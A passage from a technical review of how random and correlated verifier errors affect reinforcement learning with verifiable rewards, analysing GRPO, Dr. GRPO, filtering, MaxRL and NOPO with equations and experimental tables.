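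Rad and colleagues calculate that this effect is second order in the learning rate, so it is negligible when steps are small compared with the clipping limits. It may matter more in real training. In a 50-step test by El Mansouri and colleagues, with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 51.3% accuracy on grade-school mathematics without clipping, 57.0% with ordinary PPO clipping, and 50.3% with very tight limits. The test had no runs with correct labels, so some or all of the benefit of ordinary clipping may be unrelated to label errors. Hou found that omitting clipping lowered scores by 4 to 6 percentage points even with correct labels, when the policy took 32 steps on each batch.

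## Does random noise only slow training, or does it lower the final accuracy?

If J is positive, each update still moves the policy towards correct answers on average, but by less than it would with correct labels. In theory, random errors only slow training if it can continue indefinitely and there is no KL penalty. Final accuracy can be lower if training ends too soon or a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

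### An equation for the probability of a correct answer

Rad and colleagues follow a single question through training. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a correct answer, with probability p, or a wrong one. They assume small steps and large groups, so that random variation averages out. Three relations then determine how p changes under GRPO:

1. Let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of a correct answer. One step at learning rate η changes z by η · p(1 − p) times the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers.
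2. That gap is J / σ̃, where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Multiplying these together gives

dp/dt = η · (J / σ̃) · p²(1 − p)²

where t counts training steps. Apart from J, every factor on the right is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J > 0, p rises towards 1.
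- If J = 0, p does not change on average. Finite groups still move it at random, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift.
- If J < 0, p falls towards 0.

For any positive J, the equation leads to the same endpoint, p = 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the speed of learning but not its endpoint.

In this model, if p is exactly 0, it stays at 0 even with a perfect verifier, because the policy never produces a correct answer to reinforce.

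A fuller version allows several correct and several wrong methods of answering. When J is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start gradually replaces the other correct ones, while the remaining wrong answers become evenly spread across the wrong methods. Label errors change only how fast this happens, unless they make J zero or negative.

### How long the delay is

Rad and colleagues estimate that noise multiplies the number of training steps by roughly 1 / J, so training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. This factor is exact for Dr. GRPO because Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ̃, so its speed is ηJ · p²(1 − p)², which is J times the clean speed at every value of p.

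For GRPO, the delay grows as the policy improves, according to the paper's own formulas for late training. With e = 1 − p as the remaining probability of a wrong answer, they are

without errors: e ≈ 4 / (η²t²)

with false negatives: e ≈ √(ρ−(1 − ρ−)) / (ηJt)

Reducing e tenfold therefore takes about 3 times as many steps with a perfect verifier, but 10 times as many with a verifier that makes any false negatives. The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero as the policy improves, so the division gives the few remaining failures more and more weight. A verifier with false negatives keeps rejecting some correct answers, so the standard deviation stays near 0.3 when ρ− = 0.1, and the failures do not gain weight in this way. False positives alone do not have this effect, because all the rewards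 still become 1 once every answer is correct.

When the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%, these formulas imply that reaching 1% wrong answers takes about 1.9 times as long as with error-free labels, and reaching 0.1% takes about 6 times as long. The formulas are approximations for late training, and solving the full equation from a starting accuracy of 50% gives slightly larger ratios, as the table shows. Times in the table are in units of 1 / η.

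| Wrong answers remaining | Time without errors | Time with 10% errors of each kind | Ratio for GRPO | Ratio for Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 45.9 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 63.2 | 388 | 6.1 | 1.25 |

Groups used in practice are too small for the ratio to keep growing. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is at least 0.33 unless all the rewards are equal, which limits how much weight GRPO can give to a rare failure. Averaged over every pattern of errors in a group of eight, the ratio levels off at about 1.4 as the share of wrong answers approaches zero. For groups of 64, it levels off at about 3.

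Noise that only slows training still lowers the final accuracy if training stops too early. Under the Dr. GRPO equation, a verifier with J = 0.5 raises p from 20% to only 50% in the time a perfect verifier takes to raise it to 80%.

### Training runs on both sides of J = 0

To test the three regimes, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and measured its accuracy on 594 others. They ran each program against its tests, then randomly flipped the result, with set probabilities for false positives and false negatives. They used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

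| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicts. It rose at every positive J, barely changed at J = 0 (a gain of about four of the 594 problems), and collapsed at J = −0.1.

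The collapse was much faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, p should move at no more than about a tenth of the speed it has with a perfect verifier, yet the model lost almost all its accuracy in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest this happened because their training software gives zero reward to answers that exceed the length limit. If a deteriorating model writes longer answers, the limit adds false negatives and pushes J further below zero.

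The experiment does not show what final accuracy the runs with positive J would have reached. After 1,410 steps, the run at J = 0.7 had achieved 72% of the gain seen with correct labels, and the two runs at J = 0.3 had achieved 40% and 22%. Either slower training or a permanently lower final accuracy could explain these gaps. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about long-run accuracy.

Hou's short runs on grade-school mathematics leave the same question open. After 60 steps, a run with 10% of labels flipped had made 99% of the gain from correct labels, and two runs with 30% flipped had made 61% and 83%. Both 30% figures are well above J, which is 0.4 at that flip rate. This can happen when the clean run has begun to level off and the noisy runs are catching up, but Hou did not train long enough to see whether they would catch up fully.

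In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, random errors generally only delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi list one apparent exception, an OLMo model that finished with lower accuracy after training with a false-negative rate of 50%.

### A KL penalty lowers the endpoint

The "rate, not fate" result assumes that β is zero. With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r / β), as in RLHF. Random errors reduce the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. If p₀ is the starting model's probability of a correct answer, the best policy therefore satisfies

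p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) · exp(J / β)

The number of training steps does not appear in this formula, so longer training cannot raise the optimum. For a model that starts at p₀ = 20% with β = 0.5, the optimum is 65% with correct labels and 40% at J = 0.5. The size of the loss depends heavily on β:

| β | Optimum at J = 1 | Optimum at J = 0.5 | Optimum at J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 40% | 27% |
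| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 65% |
| 0.04 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

*DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04. At that value, even a poor verifier lowers the optimal accuracy on this question by only about 3 points. The drop is larger for questions that the starting model almost never solves.

Only the ratio J / β matters, so reducing the penalty weight from β to Jβ restores the clean optimum exactly. Unlike with flipped preference labels, this works because the true reward takes only two values, so there is only one difference to restore. The adjustment assumes that J is the same for every question.

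The formula holds for Dr. GRPO. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues analyse training in rounds. In each round the policy fully optimises the penalised objective, using advantages computed from the previous round's policy. The result is

new p / (1 − new p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) · exp(J / (βσ̃))

where σ̃ comes from the previous round. They prove that, for any fixed β above zero, this process settles at a lower p with random errors than without them. If J is positive, the policy still ends above its starting point.

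Dividing by σ̃ makes the gap much wider in some cases. With p₀ = 20% and β = 0.5 as before, and both error rates at 25% (so J = 0.5), GRPO settles at 65%, compared with over 99.9% for correct labels. With correct labels, the standard deviation shrinks as p rises, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty and raises p further. False negatives stop this process by keeping the standard deviation up.

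El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot recover the clean optimum. This does not contradict "rate, not fate", because the two results describe different objectives. When Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their equation, they also find a single stable endpoint between 0 and 1. It lies above p₀ if J is positive, at p₀ if J is zero and below p₀ if J is negative. As β shrinks to zero, the endpoint in both analyses approaches p = 1 for every positive J. When J is negative, the penalty helps by stopping p from falling all the way to 0.

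The two endpoint formulas differ because the model of Rad and colleagues applies an ordinary gradient step to the reward but a natural gradient step, which is scaled differently, to the penalty. Their formula therefore contains the learning rate and an extra factor of p(1 − p). Using the same kind of step for both removes these extra terms and gives the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues.

### Losses in training with a penalty

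El Mansouri and colleagues also measured the effect of random label flips on five small models, which they trained with Dr. GRPO on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) or the harder MATH set. The false-negative rate was always 10 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. The table shows accuracy after training without correction for the errors.

| Model and problems | J = 1 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
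|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 71.1% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | Not tested | 39.7% | Not tested | 34.2% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | Not tested | 51.0% | Not tested | 52.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | Not tested | 39.5% | Not tested | 24.9% | Not tested |

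At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B finished 27 points below its result with correct labels, while Llama-3.2-3B finished only 0.2 points below. J alone therefore does not predict the drop in accuracy, even when the errors are random. Llama-3.2-3B's drop may be small because the model gained little from training even with correct labels.

These runs do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that the runs also used a fixed number of passes over the data and no clipping, and any of the three could contribute to the losses.

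From J = 0.8 down to J = 0.3, the log-odds of Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fall almost exactly in proportion to 1 − J, as the penalty formula predicts. Slower learning over a fixed number of steps would produce a similar pattern. If all questions were alike, the penalty's weight β would have to be about 1.2 to explain a drop of this size, which is 30 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. If the penalty had an ordinary weight, the limited training time is the more likely cause.

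### Using more computation

If errors only slow learning, more computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this by having the policy write more answers to each question. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with β = 0.01. The false-positive and false-negative rates each ranged from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points, and the group size (the number of answers per question) was 8, 16 or 32. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model, for one pass over the data.

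Larger groups, meaning more sampled answers per question, raised accuracy at all noise levels but did not remove the gap between good and bad verifiers. For the larger model, the researchers summarised final accuracy with a formula that is quadratic in the two error rates and adds 3.4 points for each doubling of the group size. By this formula, a verifier with both error rates at 40% gives a final accuracy 18 points lower than a perfect one. Recovering those points would take about 36 times as many answers per question, far beyond the range the experiment tested.

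The formula is weak evidence that the gap persists, because it assumes that each doubling of group size adds the same number of points whether the verifier is good or bad. The predicted gap between two verifiers therefore cannot change with group size. The formula also predicts that training with a verifier whose error rates are both 10% gives an accuracy 7 points higher than training with a perfect one. This more likely comes from fitting a simple curve to single runs than from a real benefit of errors.

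In additional runs with equal false-positive and false-negative rates and groups of 4 to 64 answers, larger groups partly made up for label errors. With 30% of labels flipped and groups of 64, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than with correct labels and groups of 4. The same was true of the smaller model even with 40% flipped. But a developer who can run groups of 64 could also use them with a better verifier. At low error rates, the larger model's accuracy levelled off at large group sizes, perhaps because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

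Larger groups make each update steadier but do not restore its average size, so the theory does not predict that they would close the gap. Some of the benefit that Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured seems to come from steadier training. When they scored each run by its best checkpoint instead of its last, the gain from doubling the group size fell from 3.4 to 2.1 points for the larger model and from 6.2 to 3.2 points for the smaller one.

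A direct test of "rate, not fate" would train for more steps instead. Mitsuhashi and colleagues observed that noisy runs needed many more steps to reach their final accuracy, but did not study this further. They stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off in preliminary runs. With label errors, however, accuracy can still be rising slowly when the training reward looks flat. At J = 0.2, a 5-point rise in accuracy raises the average observed reward by only 1 point.

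The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the gap here. At β = 0.01 and J = 0.2, the optimum for Dr. GRPO multiplies the starting odds by exp(20), or almost 500 million, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the factor even larger. The gap could come from limited training or from random variation in the updates. The equation leaves out this variation, which can keep a policy from settling when the learning rate is constant, as it was after a short warm-up.

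### Why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math

A reward that ignores the answer has J = 0, so training on it should not improve accuracy. But according to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points in *Spurious Rewards* by training it with random rewards. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. Qwen's improvement also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

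Any systematic improvement under random rewards must come from another part of the training process or from what the model already knew. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. Clipping can favour common tokens even when rewards are random. Suppose the limits on the probability ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. A token with probability 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit because its probability would have to exceed 1, but it can fall below the lower limit. Clipping then blocks updates that would lower the token's probability further and allows those that would raise it. A token with probability 0.01 can cross both limits, so clipping can block further changes in either direction. Over many steps, the policy could therefore concentrate on what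 it already tends to write.

A policy can become more accurate under sampling without learning anything about which answers are correct, just by concentrating probability on the answers it already favors. This works if those answers are already better than its average ones. Before any training, Hou's 1-billion-parameter model answered 21.4% of validation questions correctly when it sampled each token at random in proportion to its probability, and 42.3% when it always chose the most probable token.

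Another explanation is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining (contamination). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Any training might then help the model recall answers it has already seen. The study that reported these figures found that only correct rewards produced stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. This fits the disappearance of the gain on AIME 2025.

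A third study attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model rather than to clipping. By its calculation, the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It also finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family. If that finding is right, contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot be the whole explanation either.

Pretraining seems to matter more than the model family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math, which received an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, with Llama-3.2-Instruct, a general-purpose model. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did. The comparison covers scarce data, noisy rewards and self-generated rewards, so it does not settle what happens with purely random rewards. The extra mathematical text could also have worked either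 by improving the model's usual reasoning or by exposing it to test problems.

The explanations are compatible, and the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results do not show how much each explanation contributes. Rad and colleagues also used clipping and a Qwen model in their run at J = 0 and found almost no gain. However, they used a general-purpose model and programming problems, so a specialised mathematical model could still behave differently.

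The debate affects how to interpret other experiments on label errors. If a model gains 21 points from random rewards, a high score after training with noisy labels does not show that it learned from those labels. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend comparing results against a run with random rewards, testing more than one model family, and using benchmarks released after the model's training data was collected.

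## Which costs more, a false positive or a false negative?

Youden's index J gives the two error rates equal weight. In two experiments that varied the rates separately, one error did more harm than the other, but which one was worse differed between the experiments. A likely explanation is that, under GRPO, false positives do more harm on questions the policy usually gets wrong, and false negatives on questions it usually gets right. Other training methods weight the two errors differently.

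### Two experiments that disagree

In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, the model reached 20.8% accuracy with correct labels. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when the only labeling errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are "especially dangerous".

They say that their theory supports this result, but it implies the opposite. Their formulas predict that false negatives cause a growing delay late in training, so false negatives do more harm than false positives once a policy is nearly always right, a stage this model never reached.

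Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded from grade-school mathematics problems that false negatives lower accuracy faster than false positives do, so developers should reduce false negatives first. Their fitted formulas support this only weakly. The table gives the change in accuracy that the formulas predict, compared with a perfect verifier, when one error rate is 50% and the other is zero.

| Model and checkpoint | Only false positives | Only false negatives |
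|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, last | +4.9 points | +2.6 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, best | +5.8 points | +3.6 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters, last | −14.1 points | −9.7 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters, best | −5.8 points | −4.8 points |

False negatives are worse than false positives for the larger model, by about 2 points, but the reverse is true for the smaller model, which contradicts the paper's headline claim. The paper also states that false negatives hurt "monotonically", but the larger model's formula has accuracy rising until the false-negative rate (ρ−) reaches 27% if there are no false positives. These predicted gains are probably artefacts of the fit.

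### How the cost depends on difficulty

The factor J · σ / σ̃, derived earlier, gives the share of the average GRPO update that remains when labels contain random errors. If the verifier makes only one kind of error, the factor simplifies:

only false positives: √(J × share of accepted answers that are correct)

only false negatives: √(J × share of rejected answers that are wrong)

If a policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 50 out of 1,000 answers are correct. A lenient verifier with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0 accepts all 50, plus 285 wrong ones, so only 15% of the answers it accepts are correct and the factor is 0.32. A strict verifier with ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 0.3 has the same J of 0.7, but it rejects all 950 wrong answers and 15 correct ones, so 98% of the answers it rejects are wrong and the factor is 0.83. If the policy is correct 95% of the time, the factors swap, to 0.83 for the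 lenient verifier and 0.32 for the strict one.

The table adds the share of groups of eight in which every answer gets the same label. These groups produce no gradient.

| Policy's success rate | Factor, lenient | Factor, strict | Identical labels, perfect verifier | Identical labels, lenient | Identical labels, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 66% | 4% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 17% | 1% | 30% |
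| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 17% | 30% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.32 | 66% | 75% | 4% |

On hard questions, the strict verifier wastes more groups than the lenient one. But at a 5% success rate, about two thirds of the groups the lenient verifier keeps contain no correct answer, and the updates from those groups are pure noise. The number of groups with mixed labels is therefore a poor measure of useful signal, and it would make the lenient verifier look far better than a perfect one. Xu, Li and colleagues use this measure, which they call prompt efficiency, to assess the harm from false negatives.

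The factor assumes large groups. In groups of eight at 5% success, the average update falls to 55% of its clean size with the lenient verifier and 71% with the strict one, a much smaller gap than in large groups. But the lenient verifier adds far more random variation. If most of the variation comes from which answers the policy samples, the signal-to-noise ratio still falls to 0.32 of its clean value with the lenient verifier and 0.83 with the strict one. Restoring it would take almost 10 times as many answers with the lenient verifier and 1.5 times as many with the strict one. Dr. GRPO's average update is J times the clean one with either verifier, so only the random variation differs.

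When labeling errors are rare, one false positive harms GRPO training about as much as one false negative. The two error rates have different effects because the false-positive rate ρ+ applies to wrong answers and the false-negative rate ρ− applies to correct ones. At 5% success there are 19 wrong answers for every correct one, so adding a percentage point to ρ+ creates 19 times as many wrong labels as adding a point to ρ−.

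The equation for p from the previous section turns these factors into delays. With J = 0.7, going from 5% to 50% correct takes 2.1 times as long as with perfect labels if all errors are false positives, and 1.2 times as long if all are false negatives. Going from 50% to 95% takes 1.2 times as long with false positives and 2.1 times as long with false negatives. Going from 5% to 95% takes 1.7 times as long in both cases.

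### Does difficulty explain the disagreement?

Neither study sorted its results by difficulty, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the programming experiment well. At the starting success rate of 12.8% and J = 0.3, the factor is 0.23 with only false positives and 0.52 with only false negatives. The corresponding runs achieved 22% and 40% of the gain seen with correct labels.

It also fits the direction of both results on grade-school mathematics. According to the formulas of Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the smaller model finishes at 40% to 53% with correct labels, depending on group size, so it spends most of its training below 50%. False positives should therefore harm it more, and they did. The larger model finishes at 61% to 68%, where false negatives should do slightly more harm.

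The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because a gap of 2 points between fitted curves could easily be due to chance when each setting was run only once. An average accuracy of 65% can also combine many questions the model nearly always solves with others it nearly always fails. Mitsuhashi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a moderate rate of false positives regularizes training, and cite Plesner and colleagues for it. The current version of the cited paper describes the effect as untested.

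### Training only on accepted answers

A simpler method than GRPO is to sample answers, keep those that the verifier accepts, fine-tune the model to imitate them, and repeat. Rejected answers have no influence except by their absence. If the new policy reproduces the accepted answers exactly, its success rate equals the verifier's precision, and Bayes' rule gives

new p / (1 − new p) = p / (1 − p) · (1 − ρ−) / ρ+

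*Odds Law* (2026) proves that each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (1 − ρ−) / ρ+ for any filter whose errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. How fast the odds change therefore depends on this ratio rather than on J.

Suppose the success rate again starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and two verifiers both have J = 0.7. If ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.25, the ratio is 15, and one round raises the success rate to 44%. If ρ+ = 0.25 and ρ− = 0.05, the ratio is 3.8, and one round raises it to only 17%. This more lenient verifier needs a second round to reach 43%. With no false positives, one round would reach 100% unless the verifier rejected every correct answer.

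The ratio and J can rank verifiers in opposite orders. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 80% of correct ones has a J of only 0.19 but a ratio of 20. One that accepts 20% of wrong answers and all correct ones has a J of 0.8 and a ratio of 5. One round takes a policy that starts at 5% accuracy to 51% with the first verifier and 21% with the second. However, the first verifier accepts 2% of the answers and the second accepts 24%, so a developer using the first must generate about 12 times as many answers to get the same amount of training data.

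Extra sampling is risky when questions differ in difficulty. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that more attempts at a question do not change the precision on that question, but make a very hard question more likely to contribute an accepted answer. Suppose the policy solves a question 1% of the time and the verifier has ρ+ = 0.02 and ρ− = 0. Two thirds of the accepted answers to this question are then wrong. The question enters the training set 11% of the time with 4 attempts and 86% of the time with 64. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), if a model resamples until the verifier accepts, the accuracy of its final answers converges to the verifier's precision.

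Some policy-gradient methods resemble this filter. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by that mean, so rare successes get very large advantages. In large groups, false negatives alone leave MaxRL's average update unchanged, because the lower mean offsets the lost rewards. False positives alone multiply the average update by J times the precision, which is 0.10 for the lenient verifier at a 5% success rate.

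In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar used MaxRL to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered its single-attempt accuracy from 51% to 30%, with one run per setting. When they replayed sampled answers without training, up to 42% of the gradient weight went to false positives.

They also tested a second judge, counting an answer as correct only if both the verifier and the judge accepted it. In the replay, this cut the weight on false positives about sevenfold with a simulated judge and 2.5-fold with a real one. If the verifier and the judge err independently, each with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%, the combination has ρ+ = 0.01 and ρ− = 0.19. J stays at 0.8 because the false-positive rate falls by as much as the false-negative rate rises. For GRPO, adding the judge would raise the factor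 from 0.50 to 0.80 at 5% success but lower it from 0.50 to 0.41 at 95%.

### Learning only from rejected answers

A verifier is one-sided if its rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, as with public programming tests. Xu, He and colleagues designed negative-only policy optimization (NOPO) for such verifiers. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to a question (16 in the experiments), and the verifier accepts c of them.
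2. The algorithm makes no direct update for the accepted answers.
3. It lowers the probability of each rejected answer, with a force proportional to c / G. It skips groups with no accepted answers, because rejections alone do not indicate where the probability should go.
4. The force fades as a rejected answer becomes less probable than it was under the starting model.

The force on the log-probability of a rejected answer is

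(c / G) · 2 / (1 + (π₀ / π)^τ), with τ = 0.1

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the force is c / G. Dr. GRPO gives a rejected answer a negative advantage of the same size. NOPO therefore begins as Dr. GRPO without the updates for accepted answers.

Xu, He and colleagues argue that this avoids reinforcing false positives. It avoids doing so directly, but probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of rejected answers raises that of others, including wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For a single question, penalizing rejected answers and rewarding accepted ones move the policy in the same direction on average, at least at the first step and if the answers are sampled from the full policy. NOPO's advantage may instead come from spreading probability over many answers, whereas GRPO concentrates it on the few accepted ones in the sample.

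The results fit that reading. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 1, 16 or 512 attempts. The weighted method also updates on accepted answers, but gives them a tenth of the weight of rejected ones.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted towards rejections | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
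| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO did much better than NOPO when the model got one attempt, even though a fifth of the programs that passed the public tests before training were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. With 16 attempts, however, NOPO averaged 52.9% across five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 48.9% with Qwen3-4B, and the gap was similar with Qwen3-8B.

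These main results come from the problems the models trained on, although training used only the one-sided labels. A transfer test is more convincing. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 29.5% of problems on three other programming benchmarks within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% without training.

NOPO also needs a verifier that catches a reasonable share of wrong answers. On olympiad mathematics, where the models judged their own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the errors, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with one model and 0.5 points lower with the other. Methods that learn mainly from rejections can also make the policy's output increasingly random, so the researchers monitored randomness and used the last checkpoint before this happened.

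### Should developers prefer precision?

When training uses only accepted answers, there is good reason to prefer precision, even if it means rejecting more correct answers, because precision is then the next policy's success rate. For GRPO, according to the theory, this preference is right on hard questions but wrong on easy ones. Precision is also a poor target across questions because it depends on the policy. On a question that the policy solves 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers still has a precision of 97%.

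False positives carry a further risk if the policy can learn to produce them, as Egashira and colleagues found. It therefore helps to check the accepted errors for patterns, which overall precision does not measure.

The experiments behind a more general preference for precision are weak. *JURY-RL* (2026) trains without answer keys by using a formal proof checker to test proposed answers. Allowing more proof attempts raised the share of correct answers that the checker confirmed from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed near 85% and the trained models reached similar accuracy. *JURY-RL* infers that precision is "the dominant factor", but precision hardly varied, so the comparison shows only that confirming more correct answers made little difference in this setting.

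*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls false negatives "the more corrosive direction". It found no false positives from exact-match checking in any language or model it tested, so it could not compare the two errors either. Its stronger point is that the errors are systematic, because the false-negative rate differed between languages.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each between 5% and 50%. Ten pairs of settings swap the two rates. The model did better with more false negatives in six of those pairs and with more false positives in three, and one pair was tied. They explain that their design cannot provide evidence for favoring precision, so this split does not support it.

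For each group of answers, their program made two independent random decisions. One, with probability ρ−, turned every passed test into a failure, and the other, with probability ρ+, turned every failed test into a pass. There are three possible results:

- If neither happens, the advantages are unchanged. This has probability (1 − ρ−)(1 − ρ+).
- If both happen, every result is reversed and so is every advantage. This has probability ρ−ρ+.
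- If only one happens, all the answers get the same reward and every advantage is zero.

Swapping ρ+ and ρ− leaves all three probabilities the same, so the two settings give the policy the same distribution of advantages. A penalty for missing code blocks barely affects this symmetry. Any difference between swapped settings must therefore come almost entirely from chance, and each setting used the same single random seed. This symmetry does not hold when errors are made separately for each answer, which is why Rad and colleagues could detect a difference.

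Plesner and colleagues also compared two language models as judges. Both accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge had lower precision, and the policy trained with it peaked at a score of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the larger judge. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision either, because each judge graded a different policy's answers. A judge that makes false positives has lower precision when fewer of the answers it grades are correct.

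## Errors shared by a group of answers or fixed to one question

Most of the formulas so far assume that the verifier errs independently on each answer, but many real errors affect several answers at once. A mistake in an answer key, for example, affects every correct answer to that question each time the question appears in training. Training with two verifiers that have the same error rates can therefore produce different policies, depending on which answers are mislabeled and whether the errors recur.

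### Four ways to flip test results

In the Python experiments of Plesner and colleagues, each problem has three tests and the policy writes 16 programs for it. A program's reward is the share of tests it passes, so the results for one problem form a grid of 16 rows and three columns. The researchers turned passes into failures and failures into passes with probability p_flip, in four ways:

- Each cell of the grid flips independently.
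- All three results of a program flip together.
- The results of one test flip together for all 16 programs.
- The whole grid flips at once.

In all four cases, both error rates equal p_flip, so J = 1 − 2p_flip. A program with true reward r receives p_flip + (1 − 2p_flip)r on average. An audit that reported only error rates would not distinguish the four cases.

They differ in whether they break ties. If all 16 programs pass every test, a correct verifier produces no update. Flipping the whole grid, or one test for every program, keeps the 16 rewards equal, so there is still no update. At p_flip = 10%, separate flips for each program break the tie in 81% of such groups, and separate flips for each cell break it in 99%. GRPO then divides these accidental differences by their standard deviation, which turns them into full-sized advantages.

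Flipping the result of one test for every program in a group can be harmless. If each program passes either all three tests or none, one flipped test changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2/3 and 1/3. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so the advantages stay the same. The advantages reverse only if two or three tests flip, which happens in 2.8% of groups at p_flip = 10%.

### Why a whole-group flip reverses the update

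As noted earlier, reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A, because each reward's distance from the mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same. In the earlier group of eight with two correct answers, the correct answers go from 1.73 to −1.73 and the wrong ones from −0.58 to 0.58. Averaging over whether the flip happens gives

average advantage = (1 − p_flip)A + p_flip(−A) = (1 − 2p_flip)A

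The update keeps its direction on average as long as fewer than half of the groups have their labels flipped. When 10% of groups are flipped, it keeps 80% of its size, slightly more than the 76% that GRPO keeps under independent errors when a quarter of the answers in a large group are correct.

The random variation differs much more. Independent errors average out within a large group, so every large group gives close to 76% of the clean push. With whole-group flips, nine groups in ten give the full push and one in ten gives the full push in the opposite direction, regardless of group size. These reversals average out only over more questions, or over repeats of the same question if the error is drawn again each time.

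### Results on Python problems

Plesner and colleagues trained two models on 374 MBPP problems and used the correct tests to score the models on 90 other problems. The table gives the final scores at p_flip = 10%, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| The whole grid | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
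| One test, for all programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests of one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Single cells | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

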